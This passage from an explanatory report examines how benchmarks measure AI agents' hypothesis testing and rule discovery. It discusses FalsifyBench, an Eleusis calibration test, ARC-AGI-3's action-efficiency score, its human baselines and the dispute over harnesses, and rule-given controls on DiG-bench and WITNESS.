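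| rising with equal gaps | 90% | narrower | 1-2-9 | negative | yes | yes |
| rising numbers | 60% | identical | 4-4-9 | negative | no | no |

The *share of positive tests* is 2 out of 6, or 33%. The *ratio of negative to positive tests* is 4 to 2, or 2. For a single session, either measure can be calculated from the other, since a share of p corresponds to a ratio of (1 − p)/p.

A ratio pooled over many sessions can differ a lot from the average of the sessions' ratios. Jhaveri and colleagues add up the tests from all games before dividing. A game that the model never solves contributes 45 tests, while a solved game usually contributes about ten. QwQ-32B had a ratio of 0.66 in the games it solved and 0.31 in the others, so its overall ratio of 0.36 mostly reflects the games it didn't solve.

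The examiner can use the *relation of the hypothesis to the rule* at each turn to identify which tests could have refuted the hypothesis. Three of the six tests in the table refuted it, including one positive test. The last test could not refute it because the hypothesis was already right.

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. This agent was wrong on all four turns when it was at least 80% sure, and it was later right when its confidence was lowest.

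Neither the share nor the ratio means much without a random player for comparison. Almost any three random numbers fall outside the hypothesis "even numbers rising by two", so nearly every test from a program that typed numbers at random would count as negative.

### Whether negative tests explain success

In FalsifyBench, Bertolazzi and colleagues use words instead of numbers. The player might see a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier, and must work out that the rule is "animals". On each of up to 20 turns, it either guesses the rule or names three more things, along with its current hypothesis and its reasons. The opening examples all come from a narrower category, in this case vertebrates, so the player's first hypothesis is usually too narrow, as in Wason's task. Only a negative test, such as three insects, can show that it is wrong.

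Twelve models each played 100 games. GPT-5.2-Chat won the most, 75%, and GPT-5-Nano won 12%. Models that made more positive tests won fewer games, with a rank correlation of −0.78. The pattern also appears within models, which suggests it isn't only a result of better models doing many things better. In the games GPT-5.2-Chat won, 20% of its tests were positive, compared with 50% in the games it lost.

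Losing may partly cause the positive tests, though. The share of turns in which GPT-5.2-Chat's hypothesis only partly overlapped the rule was 27 percentage points higher in lost games than in won games, and positive tests are a reasonable choice for such a hypothesis. Another weakness is that each model acted as examiner in its own games and classified its own tests as positive or negative. A human annotator checked samples of its yes-or-no answers and its marking of guesses, but not those classifications.

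Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that 92% of GPT-5.2-Chat's lost games contained at least one hypothesis about spelling, such as that all the words start with the same letter. This is partly because lost games were longer. They ran to the limit of 20 turns, while wins took 5.6 on average, so there were many more chances for such a hypothesis to appear. The share of turns with a spelling hypothesis would be a fairer measure.

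A bigger problem with the success rate is that all 100 games use one of only five rules: animal, artifact, body part, food or plant. A script that guessed these in turn would win every game within five turns, and so could a model that had learned the list in training. Only the record of its tests would show that it was guessing from a list.

Jhaveri and colleagues have better evidence about causes, because they changed how the same models tested their hypotheses. Each opening triple fits four rules, any of which can be the right one. For example, −1, −81, −91 fits "all end in 1", "the last is the smallest", "all negative" and "descending". In each of 45 rounds, the model states a guess and then tests a triple. It gets no feedback on its guesses, and the game counts as a success if any guess was right, even one the model later dropped.

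They ran 80 games with each of eleven models. Three Qwen models count twice in that total, once with their reasoning mode and once without it. Then they repeated the games with two prompts borrowed from research on people. One instructs the model to pick a feature of the example and try its opposite, as Branchini and colleagues trained people to do. The other uses Tweney's two-rule version of the task, with the rules named DAX and MED, in the form Maggie Gale and Linden Ball used in 2006.

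| Average success | Ordinary prompt | Opposites | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models that reason before answering | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models that don't | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Jhaveri and colleagues report that the two prompts improved the reasoning models from 42% to 56% on average. Across all eleven models, the average rose from 32% to 39%. The two-rule prompt made the five non-reasoning models slightly worse.

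It is also unclear whether the prompts work by producing more negative tests. They might instead help a model think of rules it would otherwise have missed. When the researchers gave three Qwen models a list of 12 equally likely rules, the opposites prompt raised the 14B model's ratio of negative to positive tests from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79%. This version was easy, however, because the model had five guesses, and five different guesses from a list of 12 will include the right rule 42% of the time without any testing.

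Reasoning mode is a clearer counterexample. Turning it on lowered Qwen3-32B's ratio from 0.50 to 0.14 but raised its success rate from 33% to 41%. With reasoning on, the two smaller Qwen models also made a smaller share of negative tests and found more rules.

The best evidence that testing habits matter comes from training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on tests it had chosen under the opposites prompt. After fine-tuning, the model found 64% of the number rules without the prompt, up from 41%. It also solved 77% of a set of blicket puzzles without the prompt, up from 57%, though it had not trained on blickets. The 8B model's gain on blickets was too small to distinguish from chance.

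Models with a higher ratio also tended to do better on the blicket puzzles, but some of that correlation could come from how many sets of objects fit each kind of rule. Three quarters of all possible sets fit the belief that "A or B" turns the machine on, but only a quarter fit "A and B". An agent that picks sets at random will therefore have a ratio of 0.33 if it believes the OR rule and 3 if it believes the AND rule. A model that wrongly favours OR rules will tend to have a low ratio and fail the AND puzzles, however it chooses its tests.

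FalsifyBench favours negative tests by design, and Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are generally broad too. A high share of negative tests in these games may therefore reflect a fixed habit that would do badly elsewhere. An examiner can fix this by including equal numbers of rules that are narrower and broader than the likely first hypothesis. An agent that makes only one type of test will then get stuck on about half of the rules. The score should be the share of tests that refuted the hypothesis, excluding turns when the hypothesis was already right.

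The scores are dated, since most of these models come from 2025 or earlier. The newer GPT-6 Astra won nearly all the unfamiliar games that Zeng and colleagues gave it. The older results don't show that current models test hypotheses badly, but a high win rate doesn't show that they test them well either, for the same reason it didn't with GPT-4o.

### Confidence and the decision to stop

An experimenter also has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, published a benchmark of this based on Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s. The model plays one card at a time from a hand of 12 and learns whether the card fits a secret rule, such as "only red cards" or "alternate between odd and even ranks". On each turn it also states the rule it currently thinks most likely and how confident it is, and decides whether to make a formal guess. It loses one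 point for each turn and two for each wrong guess.

Suppose the model's current rule has probability p of being right. Guessing now instead of a turn later saves one point if it is right and loses two if it is wrong, so guessing pays when

$$p > 2(1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The benchmark tested 15 models and settings on 26 rules, each played three times. When models reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time. The *Brier score* measures this kind of error as the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. Reporting 80% confidence and being right 20% of the time scores 0.52, whereas always reporting 50% scores 0.25. Most models partly made up for their overconfidence by waiting to make a formal guess until they reported 80% or 90% confidence.

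GPT 5.2 Pro had the opposite problem, waiting an average of 4.6 turns to guess after it had the right rule. Its confidence was accurate and it eventually solved 97% of rounds, more than any other model, but it came only fifth on points. Judging it by points alone would underrate its ability to find rules.

The 20% figure is calculated over turns, so hard games count for more because they have more turns. Imagine ten games in which a model states its first rule with 80% confidence. In eight, the rule is right, and the model guesses it and finishes in one turn. In each of the other two, the model takes 16 turns and is wrong on every one, still with 80% confidence. Its confidence in its first rules was perfectly calibrated, but it was right on only 8 of 40 turns, or 20%. The model is overconfident in the hard games, but also reporting confidence at the first formal guess would show where the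 overconfidence occurs.

Strict marking also contributes. In one game the rule was that ranks repeat in pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed that rule but added unnecessary conditions about suits and how often each rank could appear. Its answer counted as simply wrong, although the model had found the main idea.

Hugging Face did not analyse which cards the models chose to play, so the benchmark is a better measure of when models stop than of how well they experiment.

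### Rules that the agent states but doesn't test

In longer games, an agent can make progress with a wrong theory. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) studied a compressed version of the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on the games of ARC-AGI-3. In one game, the player has to make a key match a figure at the goal, and stepping on a white plus turns the key. The model stepped on the plus, saw a flash and concluded that it had collected the plus. It then walked to the goal, which opened.

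The goal would have opened whether the plus was an item to collect or a device for turning the key, so reaching the goal could not show which idea was right, but stepping on the plus again could have. Nine of 18 recorded human players turned the key a second time before going to the goal, though some of them may not have been experimenting. The model corrected its mistake some turns later.

To find out how common this was, Aioanei and colleagues had AI agents read 50 failed attempts and use the games' source code to check what had happened. The model had stated a rule in all 50. The reviewing agents judged that it had tested the rule before relying on it in 11 attempts, partly tested it in 25 and not tested it in 14.

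These numbers are unreliable. A second, blind reading of 32 of the attempts, with the same instructions, found proper tests in 21 of them, while the first had found them in 8. The two readings agreed on 17 of the 32, and their kappa was 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model may have tested its rules a quarter of the time or two thirds of the time, depending on what counts as a test. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show that the model tests less when it fails. An examiner using such readings should include successful attempts and cut each transcript before the ending, so that readers don't know which attempts succeeded.

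A program can count some kinds of tests more consistently. In 100 earlier games, the model wrote 9,170 different programs, of which 145 predicted what the game would do next. Only six of those compared the predictions with what happened. The count misses tests the model did in other ways, such as trying a move to see its effect.

Aioanei and colleagues then trained the model to check its rules, using 736 examples of its own replies rewritten to include a check. On 30 new games, the share of replies stating a rule that also included a check rose from 18% to 82%, but the number of levels the model completed fell from 141 to 55.

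The games had a time limit, and the typical reply had grown from 378 tokens (pieces of text) to 1,370. Each version also played each game only once, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. But the drop is large and goes against the result that Jhaveri and colleagues got by training on tests. The most likely reason is that every check in ARC-AGI-3 used time the model needed for playing, while in the number puzzles a model had 45 tests it could use without penalty and nothing else to do with them. All 736 training examples contained a check, so the model had no chance to learn when to skip one. A process score that simply rewards more checking would have been higher for the version that played much worse.

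### Asking for the hypothesis

Most of these measures depend on the agent's own report of its hypothesis, which may be unreliable. Jhaveri and colleagues took 100 hypotheses stated by Qwen3-8B and regenerated each one ten times from the same point in the conversation. The new answers agreed with the original 82% of the time. That is good enough for averages over many games, but it is risky to label a particular test as positive or negative based on one answer.

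An agent may also not do what it says it will. In one of the games that Aioanei and colleagues examined, the model questioned an assumption in its own simulation and proposed pressing right to test it, but its next moves began with down.

Asking an agent for its hypothesis may also change its behaviour. Chen and Klahr's questions didn't improve children's experiments, which is mildly reassuring, but a language model's situation is different. In the number puzzles, the harness deleted a model's reasoning after each turn and kept its stated hypothesis, so asking for a hypothesis gave the model a record it would otherwise have lacked.

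With software, an examiner can avoid this by copying the session at a given turn and questioning only the copy. The examiner asks the copy for its hypothesis and what result it expects from the next probe, then deletes it, while the original continues without having been asked. Aioanei and colleagues restored games and conversations in a similar way for a different purpose, and found that 19 of 40 fresh continuations from four failed attempts completed the level with no help. This suggests that one transcript is weak evidence of what an agent can do. Questioning several copies from the same turn would also show how settled the agent's hypothesis is. If the copies' answers don't help predict the original's next probes, the examiner shouldn't use them to label those probes.

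## Counting actions against people: the case of ARC-AGI-3

Aioanei and colleagues trained a model to check its rules, and it then checked far more often but finished fewer levels. Whether the training made it worse at finding rules depends on how heavily a benchmark should penalize actions taken to learn something. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark whose games they used, counts every action equally, whether the agent takes it to learn or to win. It then compares the total with the number of actions people needed the first time they played the same game.

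### The games

Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last action or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't help. ARC Prize Foundation tells the player which actions are available, but not what they do or what the goal is. An AI model is told only that it is playing a game and should win, and how to submit an action. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go", so players have to rely on very general ideas, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide.

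Each ARC-AGI-3 game has at least six levels, and the player must finish each one to reach the next. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels add new mechanics and combine them with the old ones, so the player still has rules to discover after the first level. In the game ls20, the player carries a symbol that must match a target. According to Zeng and colleagues, level 2 has refuelling stations that work only once, level 3 has something that changes the symbol's colour, and in level 5 the marker that rotates the symbol moves around.

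### From actions to a score

The score is called relative human action efficiency, or RHAE. For each level the agent finishes, the examiner divides the human baseline h by the agent's number of actions a, squares the result and caps it at 1.15:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Only actions in the game count, so reasoning or running code doesn't lower the score. These scores follow the formula in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. The formula in the foundation's technical report caps the ratio of baseline actions to agent actions before squaring it, which would allow a score of 132%, although the report's text also gives the maximum as 115%.

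The game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 4 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0% | 5 | 0 |

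The last column adds up to 7.9 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores 52.7%. It finished four of the five levels and used 28% more actions on them than the baseline. However few actions it had used, it could not have scored more than 10/15, or 66.7%, because the examiner also limits the score to the weighted share of levels finished. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

The foundation squares the ratio because otherwise an agent that took twice as many actions as people would still get half marks. It gives early levels little weight because an agent can sometimes pass them by luck. The cap stops a single shortcut from dominating a game's score.

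Squaring also pushes weak performances close to zero. An agent that finished only the first level of every six-level game, with three times the baseline number of actions, would score 0.5%, about the same as the best model at the launch in March 2026. To save money, the official tests stop an agent that uses five times the baseline on any level. Without that limit, an agent could finish every level and still score only 1% by taking ten times as many actions as people. An agent that finishes every level within the limit scores at least 4%, so the models that scored under 1% must have failed most of the test.

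### Which person counts as the human baseline

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They got one attempt at each game and usually about 20 minutes for it. Around ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it.

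The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an even number of people did, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts. People who got stuck on the level are left out. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives figures that add up to 342 plays of the 25 public games, of which 145, or 42%, ended with the game finished. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one.

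Someone who scored 100% would therefore be a good deal better than the average tester. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48%. *momom2's shortform*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, estimates 40% to 80% from the published graphs. OpenAI had a reason to prefer a low figure, but 48% is plausible given how many people didn't finish.

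The baseline is also noisy on the hardest levels, which have the most weight. Only two of the 12 people who played sp80 finished its last level, so the baseline there is the slower one's action count. Another pair might have needed half as many actions, or twice as many.

ARC Prize originally used the second-fastest person for each level. It switched to the median partly because of a level in which players had to make an early choice blindly, and a wrong choice ruled out the lowest possible action count. It also raised the cap on a level from 100% to 115%, so that one slow level would not spoil the score of an otherwise excellent game. ARC Prize reports that the changes together added only about half a percentage point to scores, for both people and AI.

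On a single level, though, the choice of reference player can change the score a lot. Suppose five people complete a level in 20, 25, 40, 60 and 90 actions, and an agent takes 40. The agent scores 39% against the second-fastest person, 100% against the median, and the maximum of 115% against the average of 47. The median is reasonable for testing whether an agent is as quick as a typical person who can do the task. To find out whether the agent is better than a typical person, an examiner should score every human attempt, including the failures, in the same way as the agent's and report where the agent falls among them. Anyone can do this for the public games, because ARC Prize has published the replays.

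### How scores rose in 2026

The table shows official results on the semi-private games, which the foundation made harder than the public ones. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between actions and summarises long conversations.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
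|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | before the March launch | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness figures for November come from two posts by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize lists the higher November scores on its results page. The page doesn't name the harness for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it evidently wasn't the standard one. It also lists 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Smaller models released in the autumn scored far lower, with 2.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 5.8% for a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

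Much of the rise came from better models. With the standard harness, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 0.4% to 70.3% in about seven months. Some of that gain could come from exposure to the benchmark during training, because GPT-6 Astra's training data runs to April, after the benchmark's launch.

The harness made a large difference too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's scores with the standard harness ranged from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the Provider Adapter, they were all above 98% at those settings, and the runs cost less. Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

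OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9%, and many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. That comparison overstates the progress because the two scores come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement in two months.

### The same model in four harnesses

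OpenAI had drawn attention to the harness in July, when it looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. After every action, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning, leaving only past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 grids, and by its fiftieth action it could no longer see the first.

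OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn and summarized old messages instead of deleting them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text because it no longer had to work out the game again at every turn. OpenAI did not report a separate score for each change, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

Zeng and colleagues ran the same model on the same public games in two further harnesses. Together with OpenAI's results, theirs give an unusually clear picture of how much the harness can matter:

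| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort | RHAE on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness of July 2026 | 13.3% |
| With reasoning kept and old messages summarised | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, with notes and the ability to run code | 62.3% |
| Schema | 96.7% |

In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its harness, AVO, scored 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5, finishing all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. AVO began as a system for speeding up the low-level programs that run on graphics chips. It has a lasting memory and a supervisor that steps in when the main agent gets stuck. NVIDIA says in its headline that AVO took the model from 30% to 100%, but the 30% comes from the semi-private games, with a different level of reasoning effort, and NVIDIA warns against treating the gap as a measure of what AVO adds. Part of AVO's interface also followed VISTA, another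 harness that had already completed the public games, so AVO wasn't an entirely general system applied to unfamiliar games.

The best recent evidence about specialised systems on unseen games comes from the foundation's competition, where entries run without internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won it in December with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using a compressed open model on a single graphics card. The agent tries short batches of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together, including reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this result how much the files helped.

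### How Schema works

In Schema, the model writes a program with two parts. The first turns the coloured grid into objects with properties, such as a key with a colour and a direction. The second specifies what each action does to those objects. Given the current situation and an action, the program predicts what the next grid will look like and whether the level will end.

In level 3 of ls20, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but it turned blue. When checked against the game's history, the program matched 138 of 139 recorded transitions. The model added a rule about changing colour, and the new program matched all 139.

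Replaying the whole history also catches repairs that explain the latest surprise but contradict something earlier. When Zeng and colleagues removed this check in a game with mirrors, the agent changed its program to fit the current level better, but the share of the full history that the program explained fell from 97.7% to 65.2%.

Searching for a plan inside the program uses no actions in the game. In the ls20 example, the harness examined 795 different situations and found a 15-step route. The model can also search for a way to set up an experiment. The harness stops a plan at the first wrong prediction, so ordinary play also tests the rules without using extra actions.

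To see which parts mattered, Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the longest human baselines:

| Version of Schema | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without the check against history | 62.3% |
| Without the search for plans | 59.2% |
| With rules written in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without stopping at a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Every part seems to help, though ten games are too few to rank the parts reliably. Without the automatic stop, 58% of the agent's actions came after a prediction in the same plan had already failed, which explains the result in the last row. In one level, the agent assumed it could reuse a refuelling station, continued for 42 actions after the first failed prediction and ran out of energy.

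*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, an earlier announcement by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, combined results from two models. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, reran any game that scored below 80 with the stronger Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score. Keeping the better of two attempts inflates a result, so their later 99.2%, which comes from Fable 5 alone, is more convincing. AVO achieved a perfect score without an explicit program of the rules, which suggests that Schema's approach is one good way to play these games but not the only one.

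### Is the harness part of what the test measures?

At the launch, ARC Prize Foundation said its official scores would not use a harness, meaning tools or strategies added for the task. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who had prepared it for these games. Human participants came to the testing centre without training or a list of strategies, and the foundation wanted the same for AI.

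The foundation also had evidence that specialised harnesses could be unreliable. Researchers had built some using only three public games, and the foundation then tried them on the rest. On a version of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. Neither game was among the three, so the harness worked on one unseen game and failed on another. The foundation concluded that success on games the designers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones, which is too strong given the tr87 result.

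In the competition, purpose-built systems scored over 70% on games their designers had not seen, which makes the strong version of the claim even harder to defend. The results don't address the foundation's broader concern that such a system might be useless at anything except ARC-AGI-3.

OpenAI objected that no test measures a model in isolation. Deleting the model's reasoning after each action is also a design choice, and it denies the model access to its earlier reasoning, which every human tester had. momom2 compares refusing a harness to forbidding models to reason step by step on the first ARC benchmark. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

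Both sides have a point, but about different parts of a harness. A record of the model's own reasoning contains nothing about the game that the model didn't work out itself, so keeping it is hard to call cheating. But a list of mechanics that often occur in ARC-AGI-3 gives the agent part of what it is supposed to discover. Schema falls in between. It includes no rules of particular games, but people chose a good method of discovery for the model, which is to write its theory as a program and check it. A high score for Schema is therefore strong evidence of what the combined system can do, but weaker evidence that the model would think of this method itself.

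A uniform harness isn't necessarily fair either, because it may suit one company's models better than another's. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about nine points with the standard harness and trails it by about two in the other column of results. For someone choosing an agent, results from a harness like the one they will use are more relevant. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, which is a sensible response to the dispute as long as people name the harness when they quote a score.

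### Does counting actions punish exploration?

The foundation counts actions because trying everything blindly is a poor way to learn, and because actions outside a game can waste resources or do damage. The baseline comes from people's first attempts, so it includes their exploration. An agent loses points only if it takes more actions in total than they did.

The squared penalty is still severe. If an agent needs as many actions as the baseline to play a level, and uses the same number again to check the rules, it gets 25% for that level. It also can't judge whether a check is worth the lost points, since OpenAI notes that models are not told how the test will score them. The human testers were in a similar position, because their $5 depended on finishing the game, not on how many actions they took.

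Exploration lowers an agent's RHAE score less on early levels than on later ones. Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 20 actions each. An agent that spends 40 extra actions on level 1 and matches the baseline afterwards scores 94%. If it spends the 40 extra actions on level 5 instead, it scores 70%. If the extra actions on level 1 teach the agent enough to finish each later level in 18 actions, it scores 100%, even though it has used 132 actions in total against a baseline of 100. An agent therefore loses more points for investigating a mechanic if that mechanic first appears near the end of the game.

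This example also shows that, contrary to ARC Prize's description, an agent can score 100% without matching people on every level, because the bonus for fast levels can make up for slow ones.

The rule that stops an agent at five times the baseline can punish exploration much more. Suppose the agent needs 120 actions to understand level 2 and then matches the baseline on everything else. It would score 87% without the limit but scores only 7% with it, because it never reaches level 3. The foundation calls the effect of the limit negligible because such a slow level would earn almost nothing anyway. That is true of the slow level, but the agent also loses all the later levels, which it might have played well. An examiner who can't allow unlimited actions could set one limit for the whole game, so that an agent can use more actions where it has more to learn.

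Counting only actions also leaves out the thinking done between them. Schema can try thousands of moves inside its program, whereas a person has to imagine them. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if it played each of the 55 games once. The foundation paid its human testers less than $20 a game. If actions are expensive or dangerous, as in a laboratory, an agent that thinks for a long time before each one may be well worth the money. If they are cheap and reversible, the number of actions is a poor measure of efficiency, and the examiner should report the cost beside it, as ARC Prize does.

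RHAE barely distinguishes between agents near the top of its scale. With Fable 5, Schema used 57% as many actions as the human baseline across the public games, but an agent that used 50% more actions than Schema could have scored nearly the same. Raw action counts still show differences between such agents. For example, AVO finished the public games in 6,624 actions, while VISTA took 7,542 with the same model.

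## Separating discovery from sight, memory and planning

A good harness helps an agent read the board, remember what it has learned and plan its moves. Without that help, an agent may score badly on a rule-discovery test even if it is good at finding rules. An examiner can look for the cause of a low score by rerunning the test with one thing changed. In a *rule-given control*, for example, the examiner tells the agent the rules. If its score barely improves, something other than the missing rules was keeping it low.

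Every such control has side effects, which can make its result misleading:

| Suspected problem | What the examiner changes | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't find the rules | Tells it the rules | The agent has more of its budget left for planning |
| The agent misreads the board | Describes the board in text | The description reveals which objects matter |
| The agent forgets | Keeps its full history and reasoning | The agent can find new clues in old evidence |
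| The agent can't plan | Lets it run code or search for plans | A program tries answers until one works |

### DiG-bench

For *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) wrote 70 text games by hand and ran a control on them in which the player was given the rules. Normally, the player knows neither the rules nor what counts as winning. Each game appears as a short string of characters, usually on one line, and the player responds with a single character. In one game lilies grow only on the graves of roses, and in another voles run away from beetles. The player has a few lives and a limited number of steps per level, but extra steps within the limit don't lower the score.

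Many of the games have a sandbox called creative mode, where the player can experiment without using up the level's steps. In one game, a player who has learned to build a bridge meets a barrier too wide for it. By experimenting in creative mode, the player finds that standing on a tilde while building makes the bridge three times as long. The sandbox usually starts from a different position than the level, so the player can't simply copy a solution from the sandbox to the level.

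Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, the most of the eight models that tried them all, and Qwen 3.6 27B won one. At least one model won in 57 of the games, while in all 70 at least one person won at the first attempt. The human players came partly from puzzle-solving communities, and some spent more than an hour on a game. Their results prove that the games are solvable, but don't show how often a typical person wins or whether anyone could win all 70.

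Battleday and colleagues then gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules, including how to win but no strategy advice. It won 69 games, up from 18. In the one game it still lost, it completed seven of the eight levels, compared with two before. It also almost stopped using creative mode, as we would expect if it had been using that mode to look for the rules. Gemini could evidently read the strings and plan well enough to win nearly every game, and most of its earlier losses came from not knowing the rules.

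In the newsletter *Import AI 469*, Clark (2026) guessed in August that AI would reach human parity on DiG-bench by the middle of 2027. Newer models came close within weeks. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra three times on the 21 public games at maximum reasoning effort, and it won an average of 18.0 with a basic harness and 20.3 with Schema. The 49 private games are probably not much harder, since Gemini's win rates on the two sets were similar. The hardest of the seven tiers is still difficult. Across three levels of reasoning effort, Astra won 17 of 27 attempts at that tier's public games with Schema and 5 of 27 without it.

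### Two patterns in WITNESS

Ning and colleagues tested 18 models on 17 private games from WITNESS, their set of path-drawing puzzle games, with 20 levels in each game. The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 24% of the levels. This score understates how well it did on the levels it reached, because a run ends at the first level the agent fails and all later levels count as unsolved. Over 85 runs, Fable 5 solved 414 levels and failed 83, so it solved about five in six of the levels it reached.

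Their rule-given control used the first five levels of eight public games. Since any extra text might help an agent, they also tried general advice of the same length about observing and testing. Both texts told the agent which action moved in which direction. The scores are RHAE:

| Model | No extra text | General advice | The rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
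| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

When given the rules, Opus 5 solved every level in all 40 runs. General advice raised its score by only about four points. Together, these results are good evidence that Opus 5 could do everything these levels required except reliably find the rules. GPT-6 Astra shows the same pattern.

Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, scored only one point higher when given the rules than when given general advice. Something besides not knowing the rules was holding it back, perhaps an inability to draw a path that obeys a rule it has just read. It may also be bad at finding rules, but these games can't measure that well until it can use the rules it finds. In such cases, examiners should make the solutions easier to carry out, or ask for predictions instead.

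The scores in the last column can't be used to compare agents with people, because the people whose action counts set the baseline had to discover the rules.

### What a told rule doesn't reveal

When an agent does much better after being told the rules, discovery may not have been its only problem. Suppose an agent has 300 actions to complete a level. It needs 200 to find the rule and another 150 to find and carry out a valid path, so it fails. With the rule in its instructions, it needs only 150 and succeeds. But it would also have succeeded without being told the rule if it had needed only 80 actions for the path, so poor planning contributed to the failure as much as slow discovery did.

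Telling an agent the rule also shortens its search for a plan. An agent with only a rough idea of the rule has to submit a path to learn whether it is valid, while one that knows the exact rule can reject most bad paths without acting. The agent also can't forget a rule that stays in its instructions. This may have helped Gemini, whose play seemed to Battleday and colleagues to get worse as its history grew. The rise from 18 wins to 69 therefore measures how much being told the rules helped Gemini, rather than how badly it experimented.

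Creative mode reduces the first of these problems, because exploring there doesn't use up the steps an agent needs for the level. Another remedy is to let the agent explore, then copy its final statement of the rules into a fresh run with the full number of steps. If the agent does as well in that run as it does when given the true rules, it had found what it needed and failed for some other reason. If it does much worse, its rules were wrong or incomplete.

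The descriptions in DiG-bench contained both the effects of actions and the way to win, so the control can't show which of these Gemini had been missing. An examiner could test them separately by giving an agent only one. An agent that knows what every action does but not the goal needs to explore differently from one that knows only the goal.

Records of play sometimes show a planning failure directly. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 text games with unfamiliar rules. In one, the player assigns guests to rooms in a haunted inn, where taboos make some rooms unsafe for some guests. An agent running on Opus 5 stated the relevant taboos correctly but filled the rooms without planning ahead, which left no safe room for a later guest. In the next attempt, it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options. Telling the agent the taboos at the start of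 the first attempt would probably not have prevented this failure.

### Changing the display

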